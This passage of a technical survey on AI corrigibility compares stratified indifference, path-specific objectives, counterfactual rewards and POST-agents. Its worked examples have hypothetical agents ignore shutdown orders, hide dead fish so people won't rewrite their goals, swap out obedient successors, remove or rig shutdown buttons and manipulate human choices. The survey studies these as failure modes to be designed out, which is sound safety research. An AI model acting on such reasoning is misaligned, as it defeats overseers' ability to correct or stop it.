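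*Counterfactuals on POMDP*, a technical note, makes the comparison using a formula for what would have happened after a different action. The agent uses its full history to infer the hidden state when the two courses of action diverge, then predicts what would have followed from that state. If the coin comes up "cook", the probability that the human would have said "tidy" is 0.5 in a model with one initial state and 0 in a model with two. The formula is meant only for actions the agent didn't take. If it were applied to the action the agent did take, it would redraw the chance events in the one-state model, and a coin that came up "cook" would have come up "tidy" half the time.

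A later definition avoids this. Armstrong (2018), in *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments*, imagines several agents that share one environment. If two of them are in the same state on the same turn and take the same action, they move to the same next state. Two models are equivalent if a single agent could never tell them apart, and counterfactually equivalent if several agents could never tell them apart even by comparing their histories. The models with one and four initial states are counterfactually equivalent. In both, the probability that an agent who waits hears "cook" while an agent who tosses the coin gets "tidy" is ¼. This can't happen in the model with two initial states, so that model isn't counterfactually equivalent to the other two.

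The one-state and four-state models are counterfactually equivalent but give the robot different goals, so designers need a model that has the right counterfactuals and also puts the randomness in the initial state. Armstrong proves that for any environment and any finite number of steps, there is a counterfactually equivalent model in which everything after the initial state is deterministic. The initial state lists how each chance event would turn out, much as an exogenous variable in a structural causal model can hold a list of responses.

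The same environment can have many deterministic models of this kind. A second theorem shows that any learning process that depends only on the initial state of one can also be defined on the initial state of any other, so the choice between them doesn't matter. *Uninfluenceable learning agents* therefore defines a learning process for a POMDP as uninfluenceable if it depends only on the initial state in some counterfactually equivalent model. Learning from the human is uninfluenceable in the one-state environment, because the four-state model is equivalent to it. Learning from either the human or the coin doesn't meet the definition, because it would require the two-state model, which is not equivalent to it.

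The general construction is far too large to use directly. Armstrong's example has five states and two actions. A deterministic model with eight states is enough for it, but the general method produces 488,281,250 states. This count grows with the number of steps.

A more serious limitation is that the construction makes a separate draw for each state, action and turn. If the original model has one initial state, this makes the human's answer and the coin's result independent. Independence was one of several possibilities for Armstrong's device that copies its input three times in four, and the data couldn't show which possibility was correct in that case either. If the coin and the human share a cause, the designers have to add it to the model. Alternatively, they can calculate the range of counterfactual probabilities that fit the data and choose the policy with the best worst case. Researchers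 have done this for small decision problems, including a simulation of sepsis treatment.

### Values that people have not formed yet

The right goal may not yet exist in the initial state. A commenter on *Uninfluenceable learning agents* distinguishes narrow values, such as having a nice time and staying in control of one's AI systems, from ambitious values about how the universe should be in the long run. Many narrow values probably exist when the agent starts. But in the commenter's view, people can make their preferences about the distant future coherent only through reflection, so those preferences can't have caused their earlier behaviour. An agent that tried to infer them from that behaviour would get them wrong.

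Another commenter replied that the values are already implicit in the algorithm that a person's brain runs, and asked why the person should care now how a long reflection turns out if the values appear only at its end. The answer was that the algorithm comes first but produces the behaviour and the ambitious values separately, and that caring about one's own reflection is a narrow value.

The policy counterfactual works even if the values don't exist at the start, as long as the initial state and π₀ together determine what people would eventually conclude. But if people form their values by reflecting, different default policies may lead them to different conclusions. Suppose that people would come to favour u after ten years without the AI, and v after ten years of discussing ethics with it. The agent's goal is then u if its default policy is to stay switched off, and v if its default is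 to hold the discussions. Both learning processes are uninfluenceable. The post's author accepted that narrow learning gives the same result in many counterfactual situations, while ambitious learning depends much more on the details.

People also can't correct an uninfluenceable process once it is running. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, because the agent may be able to get them to modify it. The designers therefore have to settle most of the details in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

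## Would such an agent do what the human actually says?

An agent that maximises W′ serves the default choice, H_∅, and treats the human's actual choice, H, only as evidence about it. If the human would have chosen u under ∅ but now asks for v, the agent still pursues u. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend the policy counterfactual to designers who have a suitable default policy, but not to people who want their actual choice to control the agent. In their wristband example, a robot with the counterfactual reward refuses to serve a drink to a customer who looks underage, even one with a wristband, unless a check has confirmed the customer's age.

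Carey's *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024) mentions the worry that an AI system might have an incentive to ignore or manipulate shutdown instructions. Stratification makes the agent's goal independent of an instruction, which reduces the incentive to manipulate the instruction but also gives the agent a reason to ignore it.

### Patient and impatient humans

In the comments on *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning*, Jessica Taylor gave an example in which patient humans leave an idle AI running and impatient humans shut it down. In this example, u rewards the AI for doing its job and v rewards it for shutting down, so the default choice is u if the humans are patient and v if they are impatient. The AI therefore tries to find out whether the humans are patient, and it uses their reaction to its real behaviour only as evidence of this. Taylor concluded,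 and Armstrong agreed, that "in some cases it will just ignore the shutdown signal".

Here is a version with invented numbers. The humans are patient with probability 0.9. If the AI keeps working, u is 10 and v is 0, and if it shuts down, u is 0 and v is 10. The AI starts work, and the work looks alarming. Impatient humans order a shutdown 90% of the time, and patient ones 30% of the time.

The probability of a shutdown order is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36. The probability that the humans are impatient, given such an order, is 0.09/0.36 = 0.25. Carrying on is therefore worth 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 and shutting down is worth 2.5, so the AI ignores the order. The table shows how the result changes if patient humans give the order less often.

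| How often patient humans order a shutdown | Probability that the humans are impatient, given an order | Value of carrying on | Value of shutting down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.25 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2% | 0.83 | 1.7 | 8.3 |

The AI obeys an order to stop only if patient humans rarely give that order. If the AI behaves so badly that anyone would try to stop it, the order is no evidence that the human is impatient, so the AI carries on even though people have the most reason to stop it.

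Other evidence can make the order irrelevant. If the AI already knows that the humans are patient, nothing they say will make it shut down. If it knows that they are impatient, it will shut down even if they like its work and ask it to continue.

Taylor also asked whether humans would ever shut down an AI that did nothing. If they never would, the default choice is u with probability 1, and E_s(a) is just the expected value of u after a. Shutdown then has probability zero, and an order to shut down can't raise it, so the AI behaves as if it had no shutdown button. An ordinary button has this problem because people install it to stop an AI that does something wrong, so they have no reason to press it when the AI is idle.

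An agent that treats an order as evidence may still obey it. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* describes a babysitting robot that tries to maximise a mother's utility function without knowing what it is. The robot thinks she wants it to take her children to the park. When she barricades the door and screams at it not to, it infers that she doesn't want this and stays at home. Her protest works because the robot is trying to find out what she wants now. A stratified robot would instead try to find out what she would have wanted if it had stood idle, so her protest would give it no reason to stay if she objected only because she had just seen it drive through a red light.

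### When people change their minds because of the agent

Armstrong discusses this kind of case in *Simplified explanation of stratification*, using the AI whose utility function is written on a piece of paper. If people would have revised the paper whatever the AI did, the AI follows the revision. But if they revise it because they have seen the AI behave badly, their change of mind is a descendant of the AI's action, and the method ignores it.

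He considers adding a variable for people's basic personalities, which the AI can't affect. The stratified agent then has beliefs about how these people think and can predict how they will react to what it does. But the only fact about them that affects its goal is whether they would have chosen u or v under ∅.

Suppose a factory AI finds the utility function u written on the paper. This function counts every tonne of steel, because nobody has thought about the river next to the factory. Clean production yields 6 tonnes and dirty production yields 10. If people see dead fish in the river, they will instead write v, which counts only clean steel. But an idle factory kills no fish, so the default choice is u. The AI maximizes u and therefore prefers dirty production, even though it may know that people will object.

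The method even gives this AI a reason to hide the fish. If people change the paper, the AI's successor will switch to clean production, which lowers u. Hiding the fish keeps the actual choice the same as the default choice. The preference for leaving people's choices alone, which helped in the lottery, becomes a preference for preventing people from reacting to what the AI does.

### Teaching and manipulation

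The method disregards people's reactions to guard against manipulation. If the AI had shown people forged photographs of dead fish, it would be right to ignore the resulting change of mind. But genuine photographs can have the same place in the causal graph, with an arrow from the AI's action to what people see and another from what they see to their choice, and can change people's minds with the same probability. Armstrong thought that one probably can't tell from the graph alone whether people are learning from an AI or being manipulated by it, and that the problem might be fundamentally hard.

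Adding a variable for whether the photographs are genuine would help only a little, because a genuine photograph can still mislead people if the AI has picked it out of thousands. The designers would have to decide which ways of changing someone's mind are acceptable, since the network's arrows and probabilities don't specify this.

In *The best value indifference method so far*, Armstrong had criticised earlier indifference methods for a related failure. They didn't distinguish between learning whether people intend to press a button and influencing that intention. Stratification makes this distinction, but it provides no way to recognise when people have learned something from the agent.

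Armstrong (2018) argued more broadly, in *The limits of corrigibility*, that a strong form of corrigibility, outside a few simple examples, requires solving the problem of working out what people value, and that this matters more as an AI's decisions become more powerful and long-term. He considered even making an AI's answers informative or accurate an unsolved problem. Paul Christiano, whose use of the concept of corrigibility Armstrong was examining, agreed that nobody had yet defined it precisely.

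A commenter on *Simplified explanation of stratification* thought there was a simple way to separate learning from manipulation. Suppose that, without interference, people's beliefs about what they value would gradually settle on some function u*. Let P_t(u*) be the probability that people assign to u* at time t. An action a helps them learn if

P_t(u* | a) > P_t(u* | null actions throughout).

For example, suppose people would give u* a probability of 0.6 after a year with an idle AI. A lecture that raises this to 0.8 counts as teaching, but one that lowers it to 0.3 does not.

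After talking to Armstrong, the commenter saw that Armstrong had in mind a different kind of learning, in which the AI changes for the better where people's beliefs end up. The proposal has no way to count such a change as an improvement. If people would never have thought of the river without the AI, u* counts every tonne of steel, and genuine photographs of dead fish lead people away from u*. The commenter wasn't sure that this kind of change was desirable. The proposal also rewards lies that move people towards u*.

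The commenter also pointed out that the agent objects only to its own influence on u*, not to anyone else's, a weakness that stratification shares. If an advertising campaign would have persuaded people to choose v had the AI done nothing, v is the default choice. The commenter wanted a richer set of counterfactuals, including one in which humans continue to exist indefinitely, because people's beliefs are undefined if there are no people.

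The same trade-off arises for systems that recommend articles. A comment on *Counterfactual control incentives* discusses a design that judges recommendations by a model of the user's original opinions instead of the opinions the system has influenced. The system then has no incentive to change the user's opinions. But if the user learns something from an article, the system will still judge its recommendations by what the user thought before.

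### Doing nothing, learning, or never being switched on

The choice the human would have made depends on which default the designers pick. Suppose a city buys an AI to run its traffic lights. After a month, officials will decide whether the AI should aim for shorter journeys (u) or fewer accidents (v).

If ∅ means doing nothing, the default choice is what the officials would decide after watching an idle machine for a month. They might think it was broken and choose u because journey times are easy to measure in a test. Their choice would then reflect how they deal with an unresponsive machine, as well as what they want from their roads.

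The default can also be a policy of learning. *Stratified learning and action* proposes an "obsessive learning policy", under which the AI would only study what people value. The real AI acts on the values it would have found if it had followed that policy. In the traffic example, the default choice is the one that a month of interviews and accident reports would have revealed.

An AI whose only goal is to learn has no reason to distort its findings. *Learning values versus learning knowledge* explains this with chocolate bars. An AI that only has to understand the term "chocolate bar" does best to learn its meaning accurately. But if its goal is to make chocolate bars and the designers have left the definition incomplete, it benefits from adopting a definition that makes them easy to produce, such as any collection of more than one atom. It might keep a second, accurate concept for dealing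 with real chocolate bars.

Several commenters objected that the example assumes the AI will fail. They argued that people manage well with incomplete definitions, and that an AI that understands language could use that understanding to interpret its goals. The post's author replied that designers must write the AI's first goals before it understands what the words mean, and that nobody had yet shown how to make it follow its later understanding. A default of pure learning is meant to avoid the conflict, because the imaginary researcher never has to produce any chocolate.

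A pure researcher might harm people to find out what they value, as in Armstrong's example of taking them apart, but the real AI only has to predict the result. Suppose taking people apart would reveal for certain whether they prefer u or v, and both functions assign it a value of −100. Studying people from a distance identifies the right function 80% of the time. Acting on the right function is worth 10, and acting on the wrong one is worth 0. Taking people apart is then worth 10 − 100 = −90, while studying them from a distance is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the AI studies them from a distance.

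This works only if the AI can tell in advance that the method of discovery would violate the values it would discover. A harmful default can also affect the answer. If the imaginary researcher would question people for a week without letting them sleep, the real AI can spare them the questioning, but it will still act on whatever they would have said when exhausted.

Finally, ∅ can mean that nobody ever switched the AI on. Armstrong and colleagues describe an AI that must maximise the reward function people would have put in an envelope if they had not turned the AI on. The AI can still put its own message in the envelope, but this gives it no information about what people would have put there.

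However, people may have no reason to write instructions for a machine that isn't running. The traffic officials might spend the month arguing with the supplier and never choose between u and v. So the designers would have to specify what the AI should do if there is no default choice.

### Four ways to imagine that things were different

The counterfactual "if nobody had switched the AI on" also does not specify why nobody did. Armstrong later distinguished four kinds of counterfactual, using the example of a juror in a trial. The judge has told the juror to assume that the defendant did not take part in a gang brawl, but a journalist has just mentioned the brawl in court.

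- In a causal counterfactual, the juror changes this one fact and leaves its causes alone. To explain why the journalist mentioned the brawl, the juror may then suspect a conspiracy against the defendant, which would suggest that he is innocent.
- In an evidential counterfactual, the juror also revises beliefs about the causes. If the defendant has the gang's tattoo and every member fought, the juror may suppose that a mad tattooist attacked him in his sleep.
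- In a closest-world counterfactual, the juror can also change what people saw and heard. The journalist never mentioned the brawl and the defendant has no tattoo. This requires some way to measure how similar two worlds are.
- In a closest-model counterfactual, a juror who knows far too much about the brawl, perhaps as an old friend of the defendant, reasons as an ordinary juror would.

In the traffic system, the differences affect the probability of a default choice. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the officials distrust the system and keep it off, and a 1% chance that a faulty cable keeps it off. Distrustful officials choose v 90% of the time, and other officials choose it 40% of the time. If the AI conditions on being off, the probability of distrust is one half, and the probability of v is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65. If the AI treats being off as an intervention, distrust keeps its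 original probability, and the probability of v is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.405.

To find the closest world, the AI might imagine that the supplier had postponed the delivery and that the officials had planned for this. To find the closest model, it might set aside what it knows about these officials and ask what officials in a typical city would choose. Armstrong concluded that the right reading depends on the purpose of the exercise, so specifying a variable and a different value for it isn't enough.

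Stratification doesn't lead to imaginary conspiracies, because the agent doesn't hold the consequences of its real actions fixed. If it has spent a month talking to the officials, it uses those conversations to learn about the officials, then predicts how the month would have gone without the conversations.

### Replacing the successor

In Armstrong's original design, the agent's successor maximises whichever function the human actually chose, which seems to guarantee obedience. But the agent that acts before the choice has a reason to change what its successor maximises, as it did in the lottery.

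In the shutdown example, suppose patient humans order a shutdown 30% of the time. A successor that obeys every order does what the default choice requires if the humans are patient and give no order (probability 0.63) or are impatient and give one (0.09), so its stratified value is 0.72 × 10 = 7.2. A successor that uses the order only as evidence always carries on, which is right whenever the humans are patient, so its stratified value is 9. The agent therefore gains 1.8 by replacing the obedient successor with this one.

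The obedient successor scores 10 on W, which counts the function that the humans actually choose, while its replacement scores only 6.4. The replacement is reflectively stable because it has the same goal as the agent that built it. An agent with the policy counterfactual is reflectively stable from the beginning, but it is no more obedient than the replacement.

The agent also has no lasting reason to preserve the button. Armstrong notes that the agent has no particular desire to keep the mechanism that lets people choose, although it wants to learn what they would have chosen under ∅. With the replacement successor in place, the button's only value is the information it provides. If patient humans order a shutdown 30% of the time, an order never changes what the successor does, so the button is worth nothing. If they order one 2% of the time, the button raises the stratified value from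 9 to 9.72. The agent would still remove the button if doing so gained it more than 0.72, or if a questionnaire could reveal the humans' patience with less loss of value.

Armstrong suggests that compensatory rewards could make the agent stable, but gives no details. Armstrong and O'Rourke adapt the compensation described earlier to a change of goal. When the agent switches from a reward R to R′, it receives the most it could still expect to get under R, minus V(R′), the amount it does expect to get under R′. They prove that the agent behaves optimally for R before the switch and for R′ after it.

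For a stratified agent, R would be W′ and R′ would be W. If the humans order a shutdown, carrying on would have been worth 7.5 under W′ and shutting down is worth 10 under W, so the compensating reward is −2.5 and the total is 7.5. If they give no order, the total is about 9.84. The average is 9, the same as for the replacement successor, so the agent no longer gains by getting rid of the obedient successor.

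Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the arrangement isn't stable, because an agent that deleted the compensatory reward would neither gain nor lose any expected reward. They suggest subtracting only (1 − ε)·V(R′), where ε is a small number, so that the agent keeps a slight incentive to do well after the switch.

This brings back a small incentive to steer the choice. In the lottery, forcing v raises expected W by 0.225. If ε is 0.01 and the agent already knows the default choice, it gains 0.00225 by forcing v.

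Compensation also gives the agent no reason to keep the button working, so it might remove the button for even a small saving. In the factory, the AI would no longer gain by hiding the dead fish, and its successor would switch to clean production as soon as people changed the paper. Until then, the AI would go on polluting the river, because its reward still depends on the instruction people would have left in place if it had done nothing.

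## How do later proposals remove the same incentive?

Researchers after Armstrong first made the incentive itself precise. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs that mark some variables as an agent's decisions and others as its utility. Suppose the agent could choose how its decision affects a variable X separately from how it affects everything else. If that choice would matter under every optimal policy, the agent has an "instrumental control incentive" on X. In symbols, there is some decision d for which

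E[W with X set to X_d] ≠ E[W],

where X_d is the value X would have after d, and the agent otherwise follows its optimal policy.

In the lottery, an ordinary maximiser of W can force v and get an expected utility of 0.55. If H took the value it would have under ∅, the expected utility would fall to 0.325. The other optimal action, tying the choice to the draw, gives the same two expected utilities, so the agent has a control incentive on H.

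Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to the utility. The lottery graph has the path A → H → W, so it allows one on H. The draw L isn't on a path from A, so the agent has no control incentive on it, even though it would make the ticket win if it could. The "intervention incentive" in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* covers this case, because it requires only a path from the variable to the utility.

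A path shows that an incentive is possible, but not how strong it is. An agent may also change X as a side effect under all its optimal policies without having a control incentive on X, as long as the change doesn't contribute to its utility. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) relates this to intention, and proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the outcome lies on a path from its decision to its utility.

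By this definition, Armstrong's stratified agent still has a control incentive on H. H no longer determines which function the agent counts, but it still determines what the successor pursues. The best action, ∅, is worth 0.325, and this falls to 0.275 if H is given the value it would have after forcing v. The agent therefore has an incentive to keep the choice at its default. Removing that incentive too requires cutting every path through H.

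### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, remove these paths from the agent's calculation. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. A person's political beliefs are an example. The agent counts only the effects of its actions that don't pass through the delicate part.

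With H as the delicate part, the agent evaluates an action a as follows:

1. For each background state, find the default choice H_∅.
2. Set A = a, but keep H at H_∅ for everything downstream of it, including the successor's behaviour.
3. Calculate W, and average it over the background states.

The value of an action a is E[W | do(A = a), do(H = H_∅)], where H_∅ varies with the background state. The original definition also subtracts the value of the default, which doesn't change how actions rank. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent maximising this quantity has no control incentive on the delicate part, because the graph it effectively optimises contains no path from its action to that part.

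The four actions in the lottery affect W only through H, so the agent gives each of them the same value as the default, 0.325. The causal counterfactual, which sets H from outside, also gives 0.325 for all four, but the two methods differ on the bookmaker's bet on whether the choice will match the human's preference.

| Action | Stratified value | Path-specific value | Causal counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
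| ∅ | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Force u | 0.30 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Force v | 0.275 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| u if and only if the ticket wins | 0.30 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| ∅, and accept the bookmaker's bet | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.375 |

H_∅ follows the human's preference, so the path-specific agent expects the two to match and refuses the bet. An outside intervention removes that dependence, so the agent accepts the bet.

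The stratified and path-specific values differ because the stratified agent fixes only the choice of utility function. It predicts that if it forces v, the successor will pursue v. The path-specific agent calculates as if the successor would still follow the default choice. Suppose that waiting for the human lowers both functions by 0.01, so that waiting is worth 0.315 to both agents. The stratified agent waits, because forcing u is worth only 0.30. The path-specific agent values forcing either function at 0.325, so it forces one of them. If it happens to force v, it avoids the 0.01 loss, but the result is worth 0.275 by the function the human would have chosen, which is 0.04 less than waiting.

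The path-specific agent has no reason to control its successor or to hide anything from people. The stratified factory AI hid the dead fish so that nobody would rewrite its instructions. A path-specific AI holds the instructions at their default value in its calculation, so it gains nothing by hiding the fish. It still pollutes the river while u is written on the paper. But Farquhar and colleagues' agents recalculate at every step from the current state of the world, so once people have written v on the paper, and would leave it there by default, the AI pursues v.

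A small example by Farquhar and colleagues has the same feature. An agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short way, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short way. An agent that treats the person's position as delicate, and holds it fixed in its calculation, goes the long way. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, this agent takes the short way.

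The researchers also scored both agents on a second reward, hidden from them, that subtracts 11 for barging. The ordinary agent scores −1 and the path-specific agent scores 1. If the path-specific agent acts at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes barges by accident and then uses the clear path, and its score falls to 0.9.

### Estimating the default, and what remains

Designers need to estimate how the delicate part would have developed under the default, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to do it. The most principled is to simulate a trusted default policy. If that isn't possible, designers can write down a rule for how the delicate part usually changes, or assume it stays at its present value.

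The simulation has to keep the background the same. If it draws a new random choice for the human, and the human's preference isn't part of the simulated state, the choice no longer matches the preference. The agent then values the bookmaker's bet at 0.375 and accepts it, as it would under the causal counterfactual.

Over several steps, experiments generally can't provide the estimate. For example, an article recommender's choice today changes who visits tomorrow, and those visitors affect both the number of clicks and whose tastes change next. To leave out effects on tastes, the agent has to count clicks from the visitors its recommendation attracts, while letting tastes develop as if the default visitors had come. No experiment can bring both sets of visitors on the same day. Designers can compute the estimate in a simulation or with further assumptions about the counterfactuals, as they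 must for Armstrong's device that copies its input three times in four.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who clicked became more likely to return, and all users became more interested in the types of article they were shown. The researchers treated preferences as delicate but allowed the system to build loyalty. All three ways of estimating the default reduced preference drift compared with ordinary training, without a meaningful loss of accuracy. They added less than 15% to training time. Simulating a default policy worked slightly better than the two simpler estimates.

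Preferences still drifted, even when the recommendations were completely random, because users in the simulation always come to like what they see. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a condition, "stability", meaning that actions not aimed at the delicate part are unlikely to damage it. They know of no general way to prove that this condition holds. They also describe a harder case, in which the content a user finds most interesting would also radicalise them. A recommender that chooses interesting content would then change the user's politics even with no incentive to do so.

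A human choice about an agent's goals may be unstable in the same way. If useful work happens to tire or alarm the people who must choose, a path-specific agent does the work and ignores how the work affects their choice.

### Counterfactual rewards and planning worlds

An agent that learns from rewards may interfere with how those rewards are computed. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) distinguishes three ways of doing this: rewriting the program that implements the reward function, influencing the users who train a learned reward model, and manipulating the program's inputs. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) use causal influence diagrams to study when tampering is an instrumental goal. They conclude that their design principles, used together, can prevent an agent from having an instrumental goal of tampering with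 either the reward function or its inputs.

One of these designs uses a counterfactual reward function. The agent works out what its reward function would have been under a default policy, and judges the real world by that function. For example, suppose a setting of +1 or −1 determines whether the items an agent collects count for or against it. People have chosen −1, but the agent can switch the setting to +1 by stepping on a tile. An ordinary agent steps on the tile and collects five items for a reward of 5. Under a default policy that avoids the tile, the setting would have stayed at −1. An agent with the counterfactual reward would therefore score −5 for doing the same thing, and 0 for collecting nothing.

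Farquhar and colleagues interpret this design as a path-specific objective in which the reward function is the delicate part, and they place uninfluenceable learning in the same family. They note that the tampering analysis assumes the reward function has no direct effect on the rest of the world. Armstrong's lottery violates this assumption because the successor acts on H. If the later agent keeps the counterfactual reward instead, the design becomes the policy counterfactual, under which the agent leaves the human alone to learn from the choice.

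A simpler design freezes the present reward function and uses it to evaluate all future states. This also removes the reason to tamper, but it ignores changes that people would have made anyway. If the programmers will revise the piece of paper in half an hour whatever the AI does, an AI with a frozen function keeps using the old text, while one with a counterfactual reward adopts the revision.

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) describes an agent that uses machine learning to build a model of a "planning world" that deliberately differs from the real one. The agent finds the action with the highest expected utility in the planning world and performs it in the real world. Holtman uses this approach to design an emergency stop button, an interlock that stops an agent before it undergoes an intelligence explosion, and an input terminal through which people can repeatedly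 improve the agent's reward function. In the terminal design, the planning world suppresses the agent's incentive to manipulate these improvements.

How such an agent ranks the lottery actions depends on its planning world:

- If the human in the planning world always makes the choice H_∅, all four actions are worth 0.325 and the agent refuses the bookmaker's bet, as with a path-specific objective.
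- If an outside coin toss sets the choice, all four are again worth 0.325, but the agent accepts the bet.
- If the human is certain to choose u, all four are worth 0.1, and the agent prepares only for u.

In each case, the agent may have an accurate model of the real world, but it takes the actions that would be best in a different world. The designers have to check every difference between the two worlds for actions that would be harmless in the world the agent plans for but harmful in the real one. For example, an agent that plans as if the human is certain to choose u could lack the means to pursue v if the human chooses v.

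### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt start from the behaviour people want from an agent they may need to stop, and define a property called "shutdown instructability". The human must be vigilant, requesting shutdown whenever it is needed, and the agent must be obedient, shutting down when the human requests it. The request must also stop any subagents. These two conditions leave a loophole, because the agent could make itself so indispensable that shutting it down would cause great harm, and then even a vigilant human would have no need to request it. Carey and Everitt show that an agent with the full property shuts down when it should, preserves the human's autonomy and avoids harming the user.

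The property doesn't assign values to the lottery actions, but it can rule some of them out. Suppose v is the function for shutting down, so choosing v means requesting shutdown. Forcing u prevents the human from making that request, which violates vigilance if shutdown is ever needed. Forcing v doesn't violate vigilance, because a vigilant human may request shutdown more often than necessary. An agent could therefore talk the human into a needless shutdown and still satisfy vigilance. Tying the choice to the draw satisfies vigilance only if nobody needs to stop the agent after a win.

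Stratified agents can violate both conditions. The AI that ignored a shutdown order because patient humans might have given it was not obedient, and the one that hid the dead fish prevented people from being vigilant. But Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a shutdown-instructable agent can still manipulate the human's mood, their preferences, or their instructions about anything other than shutdown.

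### Agents that don't mind when they stop

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents that care about what they achieve but not about how long they run. A trajectory is one full run of the agent, and its length is the number of time steps before shutdown. The agent should have "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST). It may prefer one two-step trajectory to another, but it has no preference between any two-step trajectory and any three-step one.

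A POST-agent has no preference between trajectories of different lengths, but it doesn't value them equally. If it did, a small improvement to either would make it prefer that one. It still has no preference after the improvement, so its preferences are incomplete. When it has to choose between such trajectories, it chooses at random.

Thornley then considers uncertain prospects. He argues that a competent agent never treats any shutdown time as impossible, so resisting shutdown only makes some lengths more likely and others less. If a wheel at an ice cream shop decides your flavour and you have no preference between the flavours, you wouldn't pay the server a dollar to bias the wheel. Thornley argues that a competent POST-agent similarly won't give up anything to make one length more likely than another. He calls this condition "Neutrality".

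Neutrality applies when one option is at least as good as another for every possible length, and better for at least one. A stronger condition, Neutrality+, covers the remaining cases. The agent calculates the expected utility of an action for each possible length and adds up the results:

value(a) = Σ_l E[u_l | a, length = l],

where u_l is the utility function for trajectories of length l. The probabilities of the lengths do not appear in the sum. The designers fix the relative scales of the utility functions through training, by making the agent indifferent between chosen pairs of gambles.

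In Thornley's main example, an agent has been trained to be neutral but cares only about paperclips. People want to shut it down after one step, and it can either allow this or resist and lose one paperclip. The first two rows of the table show this example, and the other two come from an objection to it.

| Action | Paperclips if shut down early (probability) | Paperclips if shut down late (probability) | Expected paperclips | Neutrality+ total |
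|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (0.9) | 3 (0.1) | 1.2 | 4 |
| Resist | 0 (0.1) | 2 (0.9) | 1.8 | 2 |
| Resist, with success as evidence of power | 0 (0.1) | 10 (0.9) | 9 | 10 |
| The same, using few resources | 0 (0.8999) | 11 (0.1001) | 1.10 | 11 |

An ordinary maximiser resists shutdown because running for longer yields more paperclips. The POST-agent compares resisting and allowing shutdown separately for each trajectory length. Allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip at both lengths, so the agent allows it.

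The agent can still invest for the future. Suppose one action earns $1 at the first step and nothing at the second, while another earns nothing at the first step and $3 at the second. The totals are $1 and $3, so the agent chooses the second action.

### The old problem of conditioning

The sum in Neutrality+ has the same form as the evidential counterfactual, but with trajectory length in place of the human's choice and equal weights. Both rules stop an agent from gaining by moving probability between cases. The POST-agent doesn't need a default action, or any belief about what people would have done under it. But it conditions on a length that its own action helps to determine, which is how infinite improbability drives arise.

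Suppose H in Armstrong's lottery is the time of shutdown, and u and v are the utility functions for short and long trajectories respectively. Doing nothing then has a total of 0.1 + 0.55 = 0.65, while tying the length to the draw has a total of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. These are twice the fixed-weight values of 0.325 and 0.75. Making the short trajectory almost certain, independently of the draw, still gives 0.65. If the agent could make either length completely certain, it would have no preference about which one to make certain.

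This can lead the agent to resist shutdown. Suppose it is equally likely to be shut down early or late, and a ticket pays 10 paperclips with probability 0.1. If the agent leaves the button alone, it expects one paperclip given early shutdown and one given late shutdown, for a total of 2. It could instead rig the button so that it is shut down early if the ticket wins and late otherwise. It would then expect 10 paperclips given early shutdown and none given late shutdown, for a total of 10. Even if the agent loses a paperclip in every case by rigging the button, the total is 9 − 1 = 8, which is still more than 2. The agent therefore rigs the button, and the probability of early shutdown falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

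Thornley discusses a related case, which appears in the third row of the table. If the agent resists and survives, it takes this as evidence that it is powerful and can therefore make 10 paperclips. He credits Christian Tarsney and Ryan Greenblatt with suggesting such cases, and gives several reasons to think they won't matter much:

- Surviving after allowing shutdown is also good news, since it suggests that people will let the agent pursue its goals.
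- Surviving with hardly any resistance is even stronger evidence of power. The agent therefore prefers the fourth row of the table, which raises its chance of surviving only from 0.1 to 0.1001.
- The evidence matters less as the agent becomes more certain of its own abilities.
- People can make resistance costly.

The middle two replies don't help with the lottery ticket. A weak attempt to break the button would barely connect the shutdown to the draw, so the agent has a reason to make the attempt effective. The agent also can't become more certain about a draw that hasn't happened yet. In this example, the last reply does help if the agent would lose more than four paperclips for each length. Setting the length from outside, instead of conditioning on it, would remove the gain from the ticket, but it would also let a bookmaker exploit the agent, as with Taylor's die.

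A POST-agent may also block shutdown by accident. In another of Thornley's examples, the most convenient site for a paperclip factory is on top of the only shutdown button. He suggests giving people several ways to stop the agent, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by chance. A path-specific agent has the same weakness, since neither method deals with side effects. If a POST-agent builds exact copies of itself, they would be neutral too, and Thornley expects it to be hard for the agent to build versions that weren't.

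### Criticism and tests

*Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* describes work from 2026 by Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others on training agents to satisfy POST. The training gives an agent less reward for a trajectory length that it keeps choosing. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, summarises the tests in gridworlds, where agents collected coins and could change how long an episode lasted. The researchers measured how evenly an agent spread its choices over the possible lengths, using the formula

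−Σ_l P(l)·log₂ P(l).

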